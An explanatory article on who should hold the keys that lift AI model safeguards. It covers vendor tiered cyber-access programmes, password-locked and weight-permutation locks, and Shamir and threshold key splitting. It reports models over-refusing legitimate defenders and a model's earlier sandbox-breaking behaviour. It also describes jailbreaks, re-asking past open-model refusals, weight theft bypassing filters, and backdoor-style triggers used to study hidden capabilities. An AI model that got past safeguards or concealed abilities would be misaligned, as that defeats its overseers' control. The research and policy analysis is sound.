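# Shared and public custody of the keys that lift AI model safeguards

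## Safeguards, unlocking and who decides now

Some of the most capable AI models come in two versions. The public version blocks certain kinds of work, and a smaller group of approved users gets a version that blocks less. Today the company that built the model almost always decides who is approved. Proposals for shared or public custody would give part of that decision to other bodies, such as a panel of key-holders, a public institute, a court or a government department.

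### What a safeguard does

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving help it is able to give. A model too weak to write a working exploit (code that uses a flaw in someone's software to break in) therefore needs no safeguard against writing one. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse. They add others outside the model to filter what users send and what the model returns. *Cyber Safety*, a guide for programmers from the American company OpenAI, describes both kinds in use on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company released in February 2026. OpenAI trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. It also used classifiers, which are automated monitors, to detect signs of suspicious activity and divert high-risk traffic to an older model with weaker hacking skills. Researchers have also built small experimental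 models in which a capability stays locked in the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, until someone supplies a secret key.

One strict setting for everybody would block legitimate users, though it would be simpler. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them. A filter based only on the wording must allow both or block both. By August 2026 many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), while the companies worried about giving criminals the same abilities. The companies responded by applying strict safeguards to strangers and looser ones to people whose identity and purpose someone had checked.

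### One model, two versions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. At launch, Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. Fable's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified.

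Such switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early figures. Anthropic reported that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in the rest. Most people would therefore never notice which version they had, and the difference mainly affects a few professions. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers to catch too much rather than too little, and that Fable would hand over most biology and chemistry requests for now.

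Unlocking means lifting one or more safeguards for a particular user, purpose or period. It is usually partial. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defenders of critical software, received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. The company planned to give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place.

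Users can also get past a safeguard without authorisation by using a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that defeats the filter. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but also that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thought complete prevention was probably impossible. Whoever holds the key to a safeguard controls only the authorised route, and that control matters less if the filter is easy to defeat.

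The pairing continued beyond the first two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again presents two versions of one underlying model, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the Mythos version.

OpenAI lifts safeguards in two ways through its programme for cyber defenders, which began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. The programme reduces refusals on some of the company's ordinary models, and it gives some users separate models with extra training for security work. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of the company's flagship GPT-6 Astra, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported in November. According to OpenAI, members of the lower of Daybreak's two tiers, Daybreak Blue, get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol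 but the standard safeguards on Astra, while members of the higher tier, Daybreak Red, get fewer refusals on both. Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Who applies, who vets and who can refuse

An unlocking key is the secret or permission required for unlocking, and a custodian is a person or body that holds a key or a share of one. In current programmes, the key is a permission attached to a customer's account. The developer grants it and, in most tiers, is its only custodian.

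| Tier | Who may apply | Work it opens up | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent), exploit development | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Anthropic, with the US government |
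| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations; individuals only by exception | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | OpenAI |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how to apply to Anthropic through an online portal. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies for everyone. All applicants describe their security work. Organisations also attest to certain security controls, which are self-reported at this stage.

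Red Team Access requires more. An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. These rules are fairly definite, and an outsider could check most of them, but Anthropic says that meeting them does not guarantee approval. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, and sets no target for Specialized Access.

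A refused applicant keeps access to the ordinary models and may reapply to the same company after seven days. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Some requests stay off limits in every tier, including those for help with extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

The reasons for a refusal are harder to determine. In October 2026 Anthropic's programme page listed five kinds of factor, including the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that it could be forced to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. By early December the list was no longer on the page, a change that nobody outside the company had to approve. Anthropic may well still consider the same factors, but applicants could not tell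 this from the later version.

OpenAI asks that individuals be at least 18, hold a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Organisations describe their capabilities and planned work. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A contract or purchase does not guarantee admission. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organisations, that it does not expect the vetting to prevent all misuse.

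OpenAI has been uneasy about this role. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, published in April 2026, it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and more automation instead. An identity check fits that promise well enough. A judgement about who strengthens the ecosystem does not, because no document settles it and somebody at OpenAI has to form a view. Both companies keep a good deal of discretion to decide cases that no rule settles.

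Once a developer has approved a large organisation, the organisation's administrators usually choose which staff get access. In OpenAI's coding app, the approved user must then switch Daybreak on, and the standard safeguards apply until they do.

Some customers benefit from an unlocked model without having any access to it. In August 2026 Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a patch cannot ask for an exploit. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 in this way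 even if they are outside the verification programme. The developer has approved the use in advance and has little need to examine each user.

### Weights, defaults and permissions

Three powers over a model are easy to confuse, and a body might have one of them without the others.

Holding the weights is the most basic form of control. Customers of Fable or Astra exchange text with a server and never receive the weights. According to R&D World, the September 2026 models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have the same weights. The classifiers are separate systems, so a thief who copied the public version's weights would have the model without its filters and could use it without anyone's permission. The developer is in a similar position because it runs the servers and can change what runs on them. Any scheme that gives outsiders the key to such a filter has to account for the ability of the developer,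 or a thief with the weights, to run the model without it.

The power to unlock a model is separate from the power to set its default, which is how it behaves when nobody unlocks it. The developer normally chooses the default. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to figures reported by Help Net Security. Anthropic maintains that the new safeguards are just as robust, and if so, the change spared many people unnecessary blocks. But it changed the default for every user at once without anyone applying, so an outside body that decided only individual applications would have had no say in it.

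Proposals for shared and public custody would redistribute the power to lift a safeguard for a particular user. This power is narrower than the other two, and a reform limited to it would still leave the developer holding the weights and choosing the default.

### Four ways to share the decision

Under a split key, a cryptographic key is divided among several custodians, and the safeguard lifts only when a set number of them combine their shares, so no custodian could unlock the model alone. Under escrow, an outside public body such as an AI safety institute holds the key and releases or uses it only when stated conditions are met. The developer might help write those conditions but would no longer judge whether an applicant had satisfied them.

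Court permission would work somewhat like a search warrant. Before the unlocking took place, the applicant would have to persuade a judge that the request met a legal standard. Under joint control, the developer and a government would both have to consent before a safeguard was lifted.

Only the last of these has a counterpart in practice, which is administrative approval by developers. The US government takes part in the reviews for Anthropic's top tier, but Anthropic has not made clear on its programme page whether a government objection is decisive. In June 2026 [US export controls forced the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time](S18). Public institutes have handled less restricted models as testers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier security model, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK institute for evaluation, but this did not give them a say over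 which customers got it. The split key, escrow and court permission remain proposals, and no deployed AI system is publicly known to have safeguards that a split key lifts.

All four would require the developer to obtain or accept someone else's decision, but requiring more bodies to agree does not necessarily make a decision more legitimate. Democratic legitimacy is a right to decide that comes from being authorised by the people subject to the decision and answerable to them. Requiring a second approval can stop a careless one without adding any of that legitimacy. Suppose a developer turns down a small testing firm, and a panel of five outside experts, whom the developer chose and who publish no reasons, confirms the refusal. Five more people have now endorsed the refusal, but neither the firm nor the hospitals whose networks it tests have gained anyone they can hold to account. A judge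 who had to give reasons, or an official whom a parliament could question, might change that, even if fewer people had to agree.

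## Three kinds of unlocking key

A judge or panel can share in a decision to unlock only if unlocking depends on something they hold, and their control is only as good as that thing. Researchers and companies use the word "key" for three different objects. A prompt password is a secret string that the user sends with the question. A weight key is a secret instruction for rearranging the numbers inside the model. A server permission is an entry in the developer's records, which its computers check before they answer. The commercial programmes use server permissions, while the prompt passwords and weight keys described here come from experiments on much smaller models.

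### A password in the prompt

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested whether existing methods could draw out an ability that a model was concealing. To do this, they built locked models with an ability they had hidden themselves. They collected answers from a weak model and a strong one, then trained a single model on both. The training examples gave the strong answer when the password appeared at the beginning and end of the problem, and the weak answer otherwise. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the weak examples carried a wrong password, such as a remark about catching a swordfish, so that the model would respond only to the real password and not to any odd opening.

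*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to access control. It is meant for users such as a licensed doctor who asks about prescription drugs and gets a refusal intended for the general public. The key is a string of ten random tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An authorised user puts the key in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation.

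The training data consist of questions, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. For a medical question with the key in front, the preferred answer is a detailed reply and the rejected answer is a refusal. Without the key the two change places. For everyday questions the detailed reply always wins. Liu and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, for a restricted question with the key as

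L = −log σ( β log [f(y₊ | λ, x) / f₀(y₊ | λ, x)] − β log [f(y₋ | λ, x) / f₀(y₋ | λ, x)] )

In this formula, x is the question, λ the key, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The model in training is f, and f₀ is a fixed copy from before this stage. Each fraction compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was at the start. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For public questions the formula is the same without λ, and the total loss is the sum of the two losses. A medical question with the key differs from the same question without it only in the key's ten tokens, so the model learns to associate the detailed answer with that string. Security researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor and usually try to remove it.

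The method worked in Liu and colleagues' tests. With the key, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 92.5 on medical questions, as marked by GPT-4, against 91.8 for a model with ordinary medical training. Without the key, it refused to answer. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 65.2 to 63.9. Liu and colleagues also tried thirty wrong strings of various lengths, and none unlocked the model. A lucky guess is therefore unlikely, but a serious attacker with the weights would have little reason to guess, because locks of this kind have proved weak against further training.

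The user also has to send the whole secret with each request, and anyone who sees it can use it. Liu and colleagues warn about leaks and concede that their key is fixed at training and distinguishes only two classes of user.

### A rearrangement of the weights

A lock that depends on the text of a prompt is vulnerable because anyone can write a prompt. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) moves the key into the model's structure. Its Tiered Language Model is meant to let developers publish a model's weights while reserving some abilities for authorised users.

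The weights of a language model sit in fixed positions in a stack of layers. Swapping two groups of weights changes what the model computes, even though the numbers themselves stay the same. The key is a secret list of such swaps. The public configuration is the model as released, and the keyed configuration is the same model with the swaps applied. Each swap is between two layers and exchanges either attention heads, the components that relate each word to earlier words, or single neurons. Together the swaps move about 5% of the weights. In the smaller of the two main models, which has 180 million weights, the key consists of 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps.

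A developer cannot add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the weights in the finished model Qwen-3-8B, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test dropped from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model has to work with both the original and swapped arrangements of its weights from the start, which takes two stages of training.

**Joint pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next word of ordinary English web text. Each training step runs it twice, once in the public configuration and once in the keyed configuration, with the swaps applied. Errors from both runs adjust the 95% of weights that the swaps never move, but only errors from the keyed run adjust the other 5%. The public configuration therefore comes to rely on the 95%. At the end of this stage, both configurations handle English and neither contains anything secret.

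**Private fine-tuning.** The developer now freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights on private data, with the swaps applied. Those weights still belong to the public model as well, in their old positions, so a change that teaches the keyed model something could damage the public one. The loss therefore has two parts:

L = L(private data, keyed) + β × KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

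The KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it compares the public model's next-word predictions with those of a frozen copy made before fine-tuning, and it is zero when the two agree. El Feghali and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.1 and compute the penalty only on public text. The penalty keeps the public model's English close to the frozen copy's, but the formula doesn't rule out the public model also learning the private ability, so that has to be tested by experiment.

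In their experiments it did not. They trained two models, one with 180 million weights and the other with 650 million. The larger model learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens of text in its keyed configuration, while its public configuration became no better at Spanish and no worse at English. They also taught it to follow instructions and scored it on AlpacaEval, a test in which another AI model judges the answers. The keyed win rate rose from about 50% to above 85% within 500 training steps, and the public configuration ended at about 15%. To measure leakage more cleanly, they invented 400 people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary, and taught these biographies to the smaller model. It recalled every biography perfectly with the key, but none without it at any point in the training.

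The extra computation looks moderate. Running every step twice, as was done for the main models, roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. In separate runs at the smaller size, El Feghali and colleagues applied the swaps only once every twenty steps, which added about 5% to the computation and gave a keyed configuration almost as good. The tiered model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary one to reach the same quality in English.

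The key is tiny because it records positions and no weights. With N positions and k swaps, the number of possible keys is

N! / ( (N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k! )

With four positions and one swap, for example, there are six possible keys, one for each pair. The number of bits needed to specify one key is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible keys. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that a key for a model with 100 billion weights would take about 266 KiB, small enough to send by email. An adapter, the usual add-on file of extra weights, would take 1.9 GiB for similar performance. The estimate for the key assumes an ideal encoding, and nobody has yet trained a model with this kind of key at that size. Their current key files are larger than an ideal encoding would be.

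### How strong the weight lock is

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks in which the attacker has the weights. In one, the attacker also has half of the biographies and trains the public configuration on them. After 100 passes through that half, the model still showed no knowledge of the other half, the same result as for a model that had never been trained on any of them. This is encouraging, but invented biographies make a lenient test because one person's salary gives no clue to another's. Practice on some virology problems, by contrast, might well revive a general ability to solve others.

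Another attacker might steal only part of the key. El Feghali and colleagues tested this by applying random portions of the swaps, with a hundred draws at each size. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply. A leaked fragment of the list would therefore reveal little, though cryptographers have better ways to divide a secret than cutting it into pieces.

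The last attacker looks at the sizes of the weights, where fine-tuning leaves a trace. Given the number of units the key moves, a simple detector could pick them out with a score of about 54%, where 100% would mean no misses and no false alarms. It could not match the units to each other, and those matches make up most of the secret.

The paper limits its claims to what this evidence supports. Its models are very small, and it notes that larger ones may leak in ways these did not. The tests use Spanish, instruction-following and invented salaries in place of dangerous abilities, which models of this size do not have. The paper offers no cryptographic proof, and an attacker with a lot of computing power could search for the swaps systematically or study the model's internal activity. Three failed attacks are much weaker evidence than a proof or years of failed attempts by outsiders.

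Another difficulty is that the lock covers only what the model learns in private fine-tuning, while both configurations share everything from pretraining. Spanish was easy to hold back because the pretraining text was English. But skill at writing exploits grows largely out of skill at programming, which public users want and the model learns from the same general text. A developer would have to keep the dangerous part out of pretraining and teach it separately afterwards, and it is far from clear that it can be separated so neatly from ordinary programming skill.

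### A permission on the server

A server permission gives the user no secret that works anywhere else. The server identifies the user through a login and identity checks, then applies the matching safeguards without changing the model.

Some designs combine a server check with a lock inside the model. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, adds a piece of code just before the model's internal result is turned into words. If the request carries the right key, or the server vouches for the user's role, the model answers normally. Otherwise the code scrambles the result, and in normal service the user just sees a notice that the request is blocked. Khan assumes that nobody can remove this code from the serving system, which is reasonable for customers but doesn't hold for whoever administers the server.

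The three keys give a custodian quite different powers:

| | Prompt password | Weight key | Server permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | By retraining the model or blocking the string, if the developer still hosts the model | None once a user has the key and the weights | At once, by the server's operator |
| Logging | Only on a hosted model | None on the user's own machine | Every request, if the operator keeps records |
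| Limiting to one purpose | Opens a fixed body of knowledge | Opens whatever ability the developer trained into that tier | Can differ by user, task and period |
| Whom it binds | Users without the string who cannot retrain the model | Holders of the weights without the key, so far as tests show | Customers, but not the operator |

### Taking a key back

A custodian who approves the wrong applicant can easily revoke a server permission, and Anthropic reserves the right to do so. The custodian cannot recall a released weight key, because its holder can quickly copy it and needs it only once. After applying the swaps, the holder can save the rearranged model, which stays unlocked even if every copy of the key disappears.

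New keys do not solve this. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a lock for owners who update their models often. The owner sets a small group of important weights to zero in the distributed copy, and the missing values are the key. Without them the whole model is useless, with an accuracy of 1.02% on an image test with 100 categories, about the same as random guessing. All later updates change only the missing values, so the owner can send authorised users a new key and leave the rest of the model as it is. But because the rest never changes, an old key still restores the old version, and a customer who is refused a new key can keep using every version they already have a key for.

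The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring users, banning them and withdrawing a model all require control over access to it, so a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all three measures. A weight key would reduce this loss, since most people who download the model would have only the public configuration, but the developer could not use any of these measures against anyone who got the key.

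When someone runs an unlocked model on a private computer, the developer and the custodians get no log, so they cannot check whether the work matched the application. If the model runs on a server, the server can record each request. Unless a contract or law provides otherwise, the log belongs to the server's operator, and an outside custodian sees only what the operator passes on.

### Limiting a key to one purpose

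Restricting a model by purpose is harder than restricting it by ability, because a key that unlocks virology works for a poisoner as well as a vaccine designer. A developer can, however, divide abilities into smaller parts and give each its own key. Khan tried this with three roles, for general questions, programming and mathematics. On two small models, the right key unlocked its own role at least 91% of the time, and a wrong key unlocked another role at most 10% of the time. The samples were small, and a 10% failure rate would be too high for hazardous biology.

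El Feghali and colleagues built a version with three keys, which gave access to German, then Turkish, then Spanish. The tiers are nested, so a user at the top gets everything below. This suits a system of security clearances better than the arrangement Anthropic planned for biologists, which was to unlock biology while keeping cybersecurity locked. The three keys move separate groups of weights, so independent keys may be possible, but the training covered only the nested combinations.

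A server can be more precise because it handles each request separately. It can lift one filter and leave another in place, end the permission on a set date, and stop a user whose requests stray from the stated work. It could also apply a weight key itself for one approved job, then reverse the swaps. In El Feghali and colleagues' timings, rearranging the weights took about 41 milliseconds for a model with 30 billion of them. Custodians could then approve one use at a time without giving the user the key, and they would regain the ability to revoke access and log use, which they lose when they release a key. But they would again have to trust the server's operator, because the operator has the key in memory while the job runs and could keep it.

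### Whom a key can bind

The operator is normally the developer, the party that shared custody is supposed to restrain. A server permission does not bind the developer, which can change what its servers run. If the rules required a safety institute to approve every unlocking, only a contract, a law, an inspection or concern for its reputation would make the developer wait for approval.

With a weight key, the lock is part of the model, but the developer still has the full list of swaps long before any custodian does, because each keyed training pass applies them. The developer would have to delete its own copy after handing the key over, and outsiders have no obvious way to check that it did. It also has the private data and could use it to teach the locked ability to another model. The same holds for a prompt password, which the developer writes into the training examples.

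A weight key may restrict even outsiders who get hold of the weights. Separate filters aren't copied along with the weights, so they don't restrict a thief. A thief who copies a tiered model gets only the public configuration and would have to solve a hard puzzle to unlock the rest. Special hardware does not give the same protection. Wang and colleagues note that a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, protects a model while it runs there, but a working copy that leaves the enclave runs anywhere. This is an argument for weight keys if a custodian is worried about theft and the keys work at full scale.

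A key to one company's model does not restrict people who use another developer's model. If another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, a refused applicant can download that model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered its testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of these models, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

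Two organisations have measured how soon a comparable open model appears. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It used an index that combines many tests, and the gap of 8 points was about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cybersecurity, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models four months older, and on long simulated attacks it matched one almost seven months older. The newest cybersecurity figure, from Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, put the successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed leaders in October 2026. Epoch and AISI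 use different tests, so their cybersecurity figures do not show that the gap has widened.

These numbers may make the open models look closer to the closed ones than they are. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The American testing body CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models. Kimi K3, a later open model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but still trailed the US leaders by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. AISI adds that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The result also covers only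 cybersecurity, so custodians cannot use it to judge the gap in biology, the other main field behind these locks.

Even a lagging model can do harm. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. No custodian of Anthropic's or OpenAI's keys had any say in that. On the present figures, custody of one developer's key delays wider access to a given level of hacking ability by about half a year, perhaps longer at the very top. Each new closed model begins a new period of delay, but a custodian who takes two months to decide on an application uses up a third of the time in which the decision matters most.

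## Splitting a key among several custodians

A custodian who holds a whole unlocking key can use it without asking anyone, and if that custodian loses it, nobody can unlock the model. Spare copies guard against loss but make the key easier to steal. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a solution that cryptographers still use. It divides a secret into pieces, called shares, and gives one to each of n people. Any t of them can recover the secret together, but t − 1 of them learn nothing about it, even by pooling their shares. This rule is called a t-of-n threshold.

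Ordinary locks can do this job only clumsily, so Shamir used a curve instead. He quotes a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 padlocks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

### Points on a curve

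Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. In general, t points determine exactly one polynomial of degree t − 1 or lower. Shamir's scheme uses the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

The secret, s, is the value of the polynomial at x = 0. Whoever sets up the scheme picks the other coefficients at random and gives custodian 1 the value f(1), custodian 2 the value f(2), and so on. The "mod p" means that after every step one keeps only the remainder on division by p, a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of custodians. The whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 then form a finite field, a set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) and always get another member of the set.

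For example, a 3-of-5 scheme with p = 17 and the secret 11 needs a polynomial of degree 2. If the random coefficients are 7 and 3, the polynomial is f(x) = 11 + 7x + 3x².

| Custodian | Value before taking the remainder | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 7 + 3 = 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 + 14 + 12 = 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 + 21 + 27 = 59 | 8 |
| 4 | 11 + 28 + 48 = 87 | 2 |
| 5 | 11 + 35 + 75 = 121 | 2 |

Custodians 4 and 5 happen to have the same number as their share. This does no harm, because reconstructing the key uses each share together with its holder's position on the curve, and the two positions differ.

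To recover the secret, custodians multiply their shares by fixed numbers called Lagrange weights and add the results. The weights depend only on who is present. For each of the other custodians present, one divides that custodian's number by the same number minus one's own, then multiplies the results together. With custodians 1, 2 and 3 present, the weights are

- custodian 1: 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3
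- custodian 2: 1/(1 − 2) × 3/(3 − 2) = −3
- custodian 3: 1/(1 − 3) × 2/(2 − 3) = 1

and the secret is 3 × 4 − 3 × 3 + 1 × 8 = 11. Any other three would reach the same answer. Custodians 1, 4 and 5 have weights 13, 4 and 1 in this field, and 13 × 4 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 62, which leaves 11 when divided by 17.

If only custodians 1 and 2 conspire, they can work out the first two terms, 12 − 9 = 3, so they know that the secret is 3 plus custodian 3's share, but they don't know that share. If it were 0, the secret would be 3; if it were 1, the secret would be 4, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Because the coefficients were random, all 17 are equally likely. The two conspirators therefore know no more about the secret than a stranger would, and more computing power would not help them.

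Without the remainders, in ordinary arithmetic with positive whole numbers, custodian 1 would hold 21 and know that the secret was no larger than 21. The small prime is only for illustration, because anyone could try all 17 possible secrets. For a 256-bit key, the prime would have about 77 digits.

### Why slices are not shares

If a weight key, the secret list of swaps from the previous section, were cut into 20 equal slices for 20 custodians, any 19 of them would together hold 95% of it. In the tests on Tiered Language Models, a partial key began to work once more than 90% of the swaps were in place, so the twentieth custodian's refusal might do little to stop the others. Under a 20-of-20 Shamir scheme, the other 19 would learn nothing about the list from their shares except its length.

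Slices also protect poorly against accidental loss, since each one exists in a single place. In the 3-of-5 scheme, three custodians can still recover the key if the other two lose their shares.

A Shamir share is as long as the secret it protects, which is slightly inconvenient for a weight key of a few hundred kilobytes. A developer would probably encrypt the key's list of swaps with a short random key and split only the short key. The developer could then store the encrypted list on any ordinary server.

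Custodians can also replace their shares without changing the secret. Shamir's method is to draw a new random polynomial with the same value at zero and give each custodian a point on it. If someone steals one share before the replacement and two after it, they have three points from two different curves and cannot combine them. Replacing the shares also makes a departed custodian's copy of an old share useless, provided that enough of the remaining custodians destroy their old shares.

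Splitting the key does not protect the model. Shamir's proof covers only what someone can learn from the shares, and an attacker who has the weights can ignore the shares and search the model for the swaps.

### The dealer problem

In the basic scheme, a dealer picks the polynomial and hands out the points. The dealer knows the secret and could keep a copy. A dishonest or careless dealer could also hand out shares that do not lie on the same curve, and the custodians might discover this only when they tried to use them.

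Verifiable secret sharing deals with the bad shares. In the cryptographer Paul Feldman's 1987 version, the dealer also publishes a disguised copy of each coefficient. The dealer makes each copy by raising a fixed public number to the power of the coefficient, modulo a second prime. This is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to undo it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are of realistic size.

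For the example above, the fixed number could be 8 and the second prime 103, since powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps and so match the arithmetic of the shares. The coefficients 11, 7 and 3 become 8¹¹ = 23, 8⁷ = 72 and 8³ = 100. Custodian 2, who received the share 3, computes two numbers:

- from the share: 8³ = 100
- from the published values: 23 × 72² × 100⁴ = 100

The two lines match, so the share is good. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the second line recomputes 11 + 7 × 2 + 3 × 4 in the exponent without revealing the coefficients. If the dealer had sent 4 instead, the first line would have been 79 and custodian 2 could have complained.

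Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each custodian draws a random polynomial, sends every other custodian a point on it, and publishes values that let them check those points. Each then adds up the points received. The totals lie on a new curve whose value at zero is the sum of the five starting secrets. If those were 5, 9, 2, 16 and 13, the sum would be 45, which is 11 modulo 17. Each custodian now holds a share of 11, but none has seen that number, and no one can learn it unless three of them pool their shares.

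Distributed generation cannot produce a weight key, because the developer already knows the key from training and can only act as dealer. Verifiable sharing would assure the custodians that their shares are consistent with one another, but the developer could still have shared the wrong key, and they would not find out until they rebuilt it and tried it on the model. Distributed generation suits keys that the developer never has to know.

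### Rebuilding the key or signing a request

Custodians can use their shares in two ways, and for AI models the choice between them matters more than the choice of threshold.

The simpler way to use a split key is to rebuild it. Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques electronically. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. A machine accepts any three cards, reconstructs the signing key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key, so it holds no secret between cheques. However, the machine has the entire key while it is signing, and the executives depend on it to erase the key afterwards.

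This dependence is severe for a weight key, because nobody can recall the key after its release. When custodians combine their shares on one machine, they in effect decide on all later uses at once, even if the application they were reviewing was narrow.

The alternative is threshold signing, in which the custodians never assemble the key. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify how a threshold number of share-holders can produce one together. An ordinary Schnorr signer picks a fresh random number r, publishes a disguised copy of it, and computes

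z = r + c × s

where s is the private key and c is a number that depends on the message, the public key and the disguised r. The private key enters this formula only through one multiplication and one addition, so the custodians can divide the work. Each custodian i picks a random rᵢ and computes

zᵢ = rᵢ + c × (Lagrange weight of i) × (share of i)

and the sum of these answers is the same z that the whole key would have given.

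The earlier numbers show it. Let c be 2, and let custodians 1, 2 and 3 pick 5, 7 and 10.

- Custodian 1 answers 5 + 2 × 3 × 4 = 29, which leaves 12.
- Custodian 2 answers 7 + 2 × (−3) × 3 = −11, which leaves 6.
- Custodian 3 answers 10 + 2 × 1 × 8 = 26, which leaves 9.

The answers add up to 27, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. A single signer with the key 11 and the random number 22 would have computed 22 + 2 × 11 = 44, which leaves the same remainder, but here the key 11 never appeared on anyone's machine. Anyone can check the signature using only public numbers. Modulo 103, the public key is 8¹¹ = 23, the disguised random number is 8²² = 14, and the signature is valid because 8¹⁰ and 14 × 23² both equal 93.

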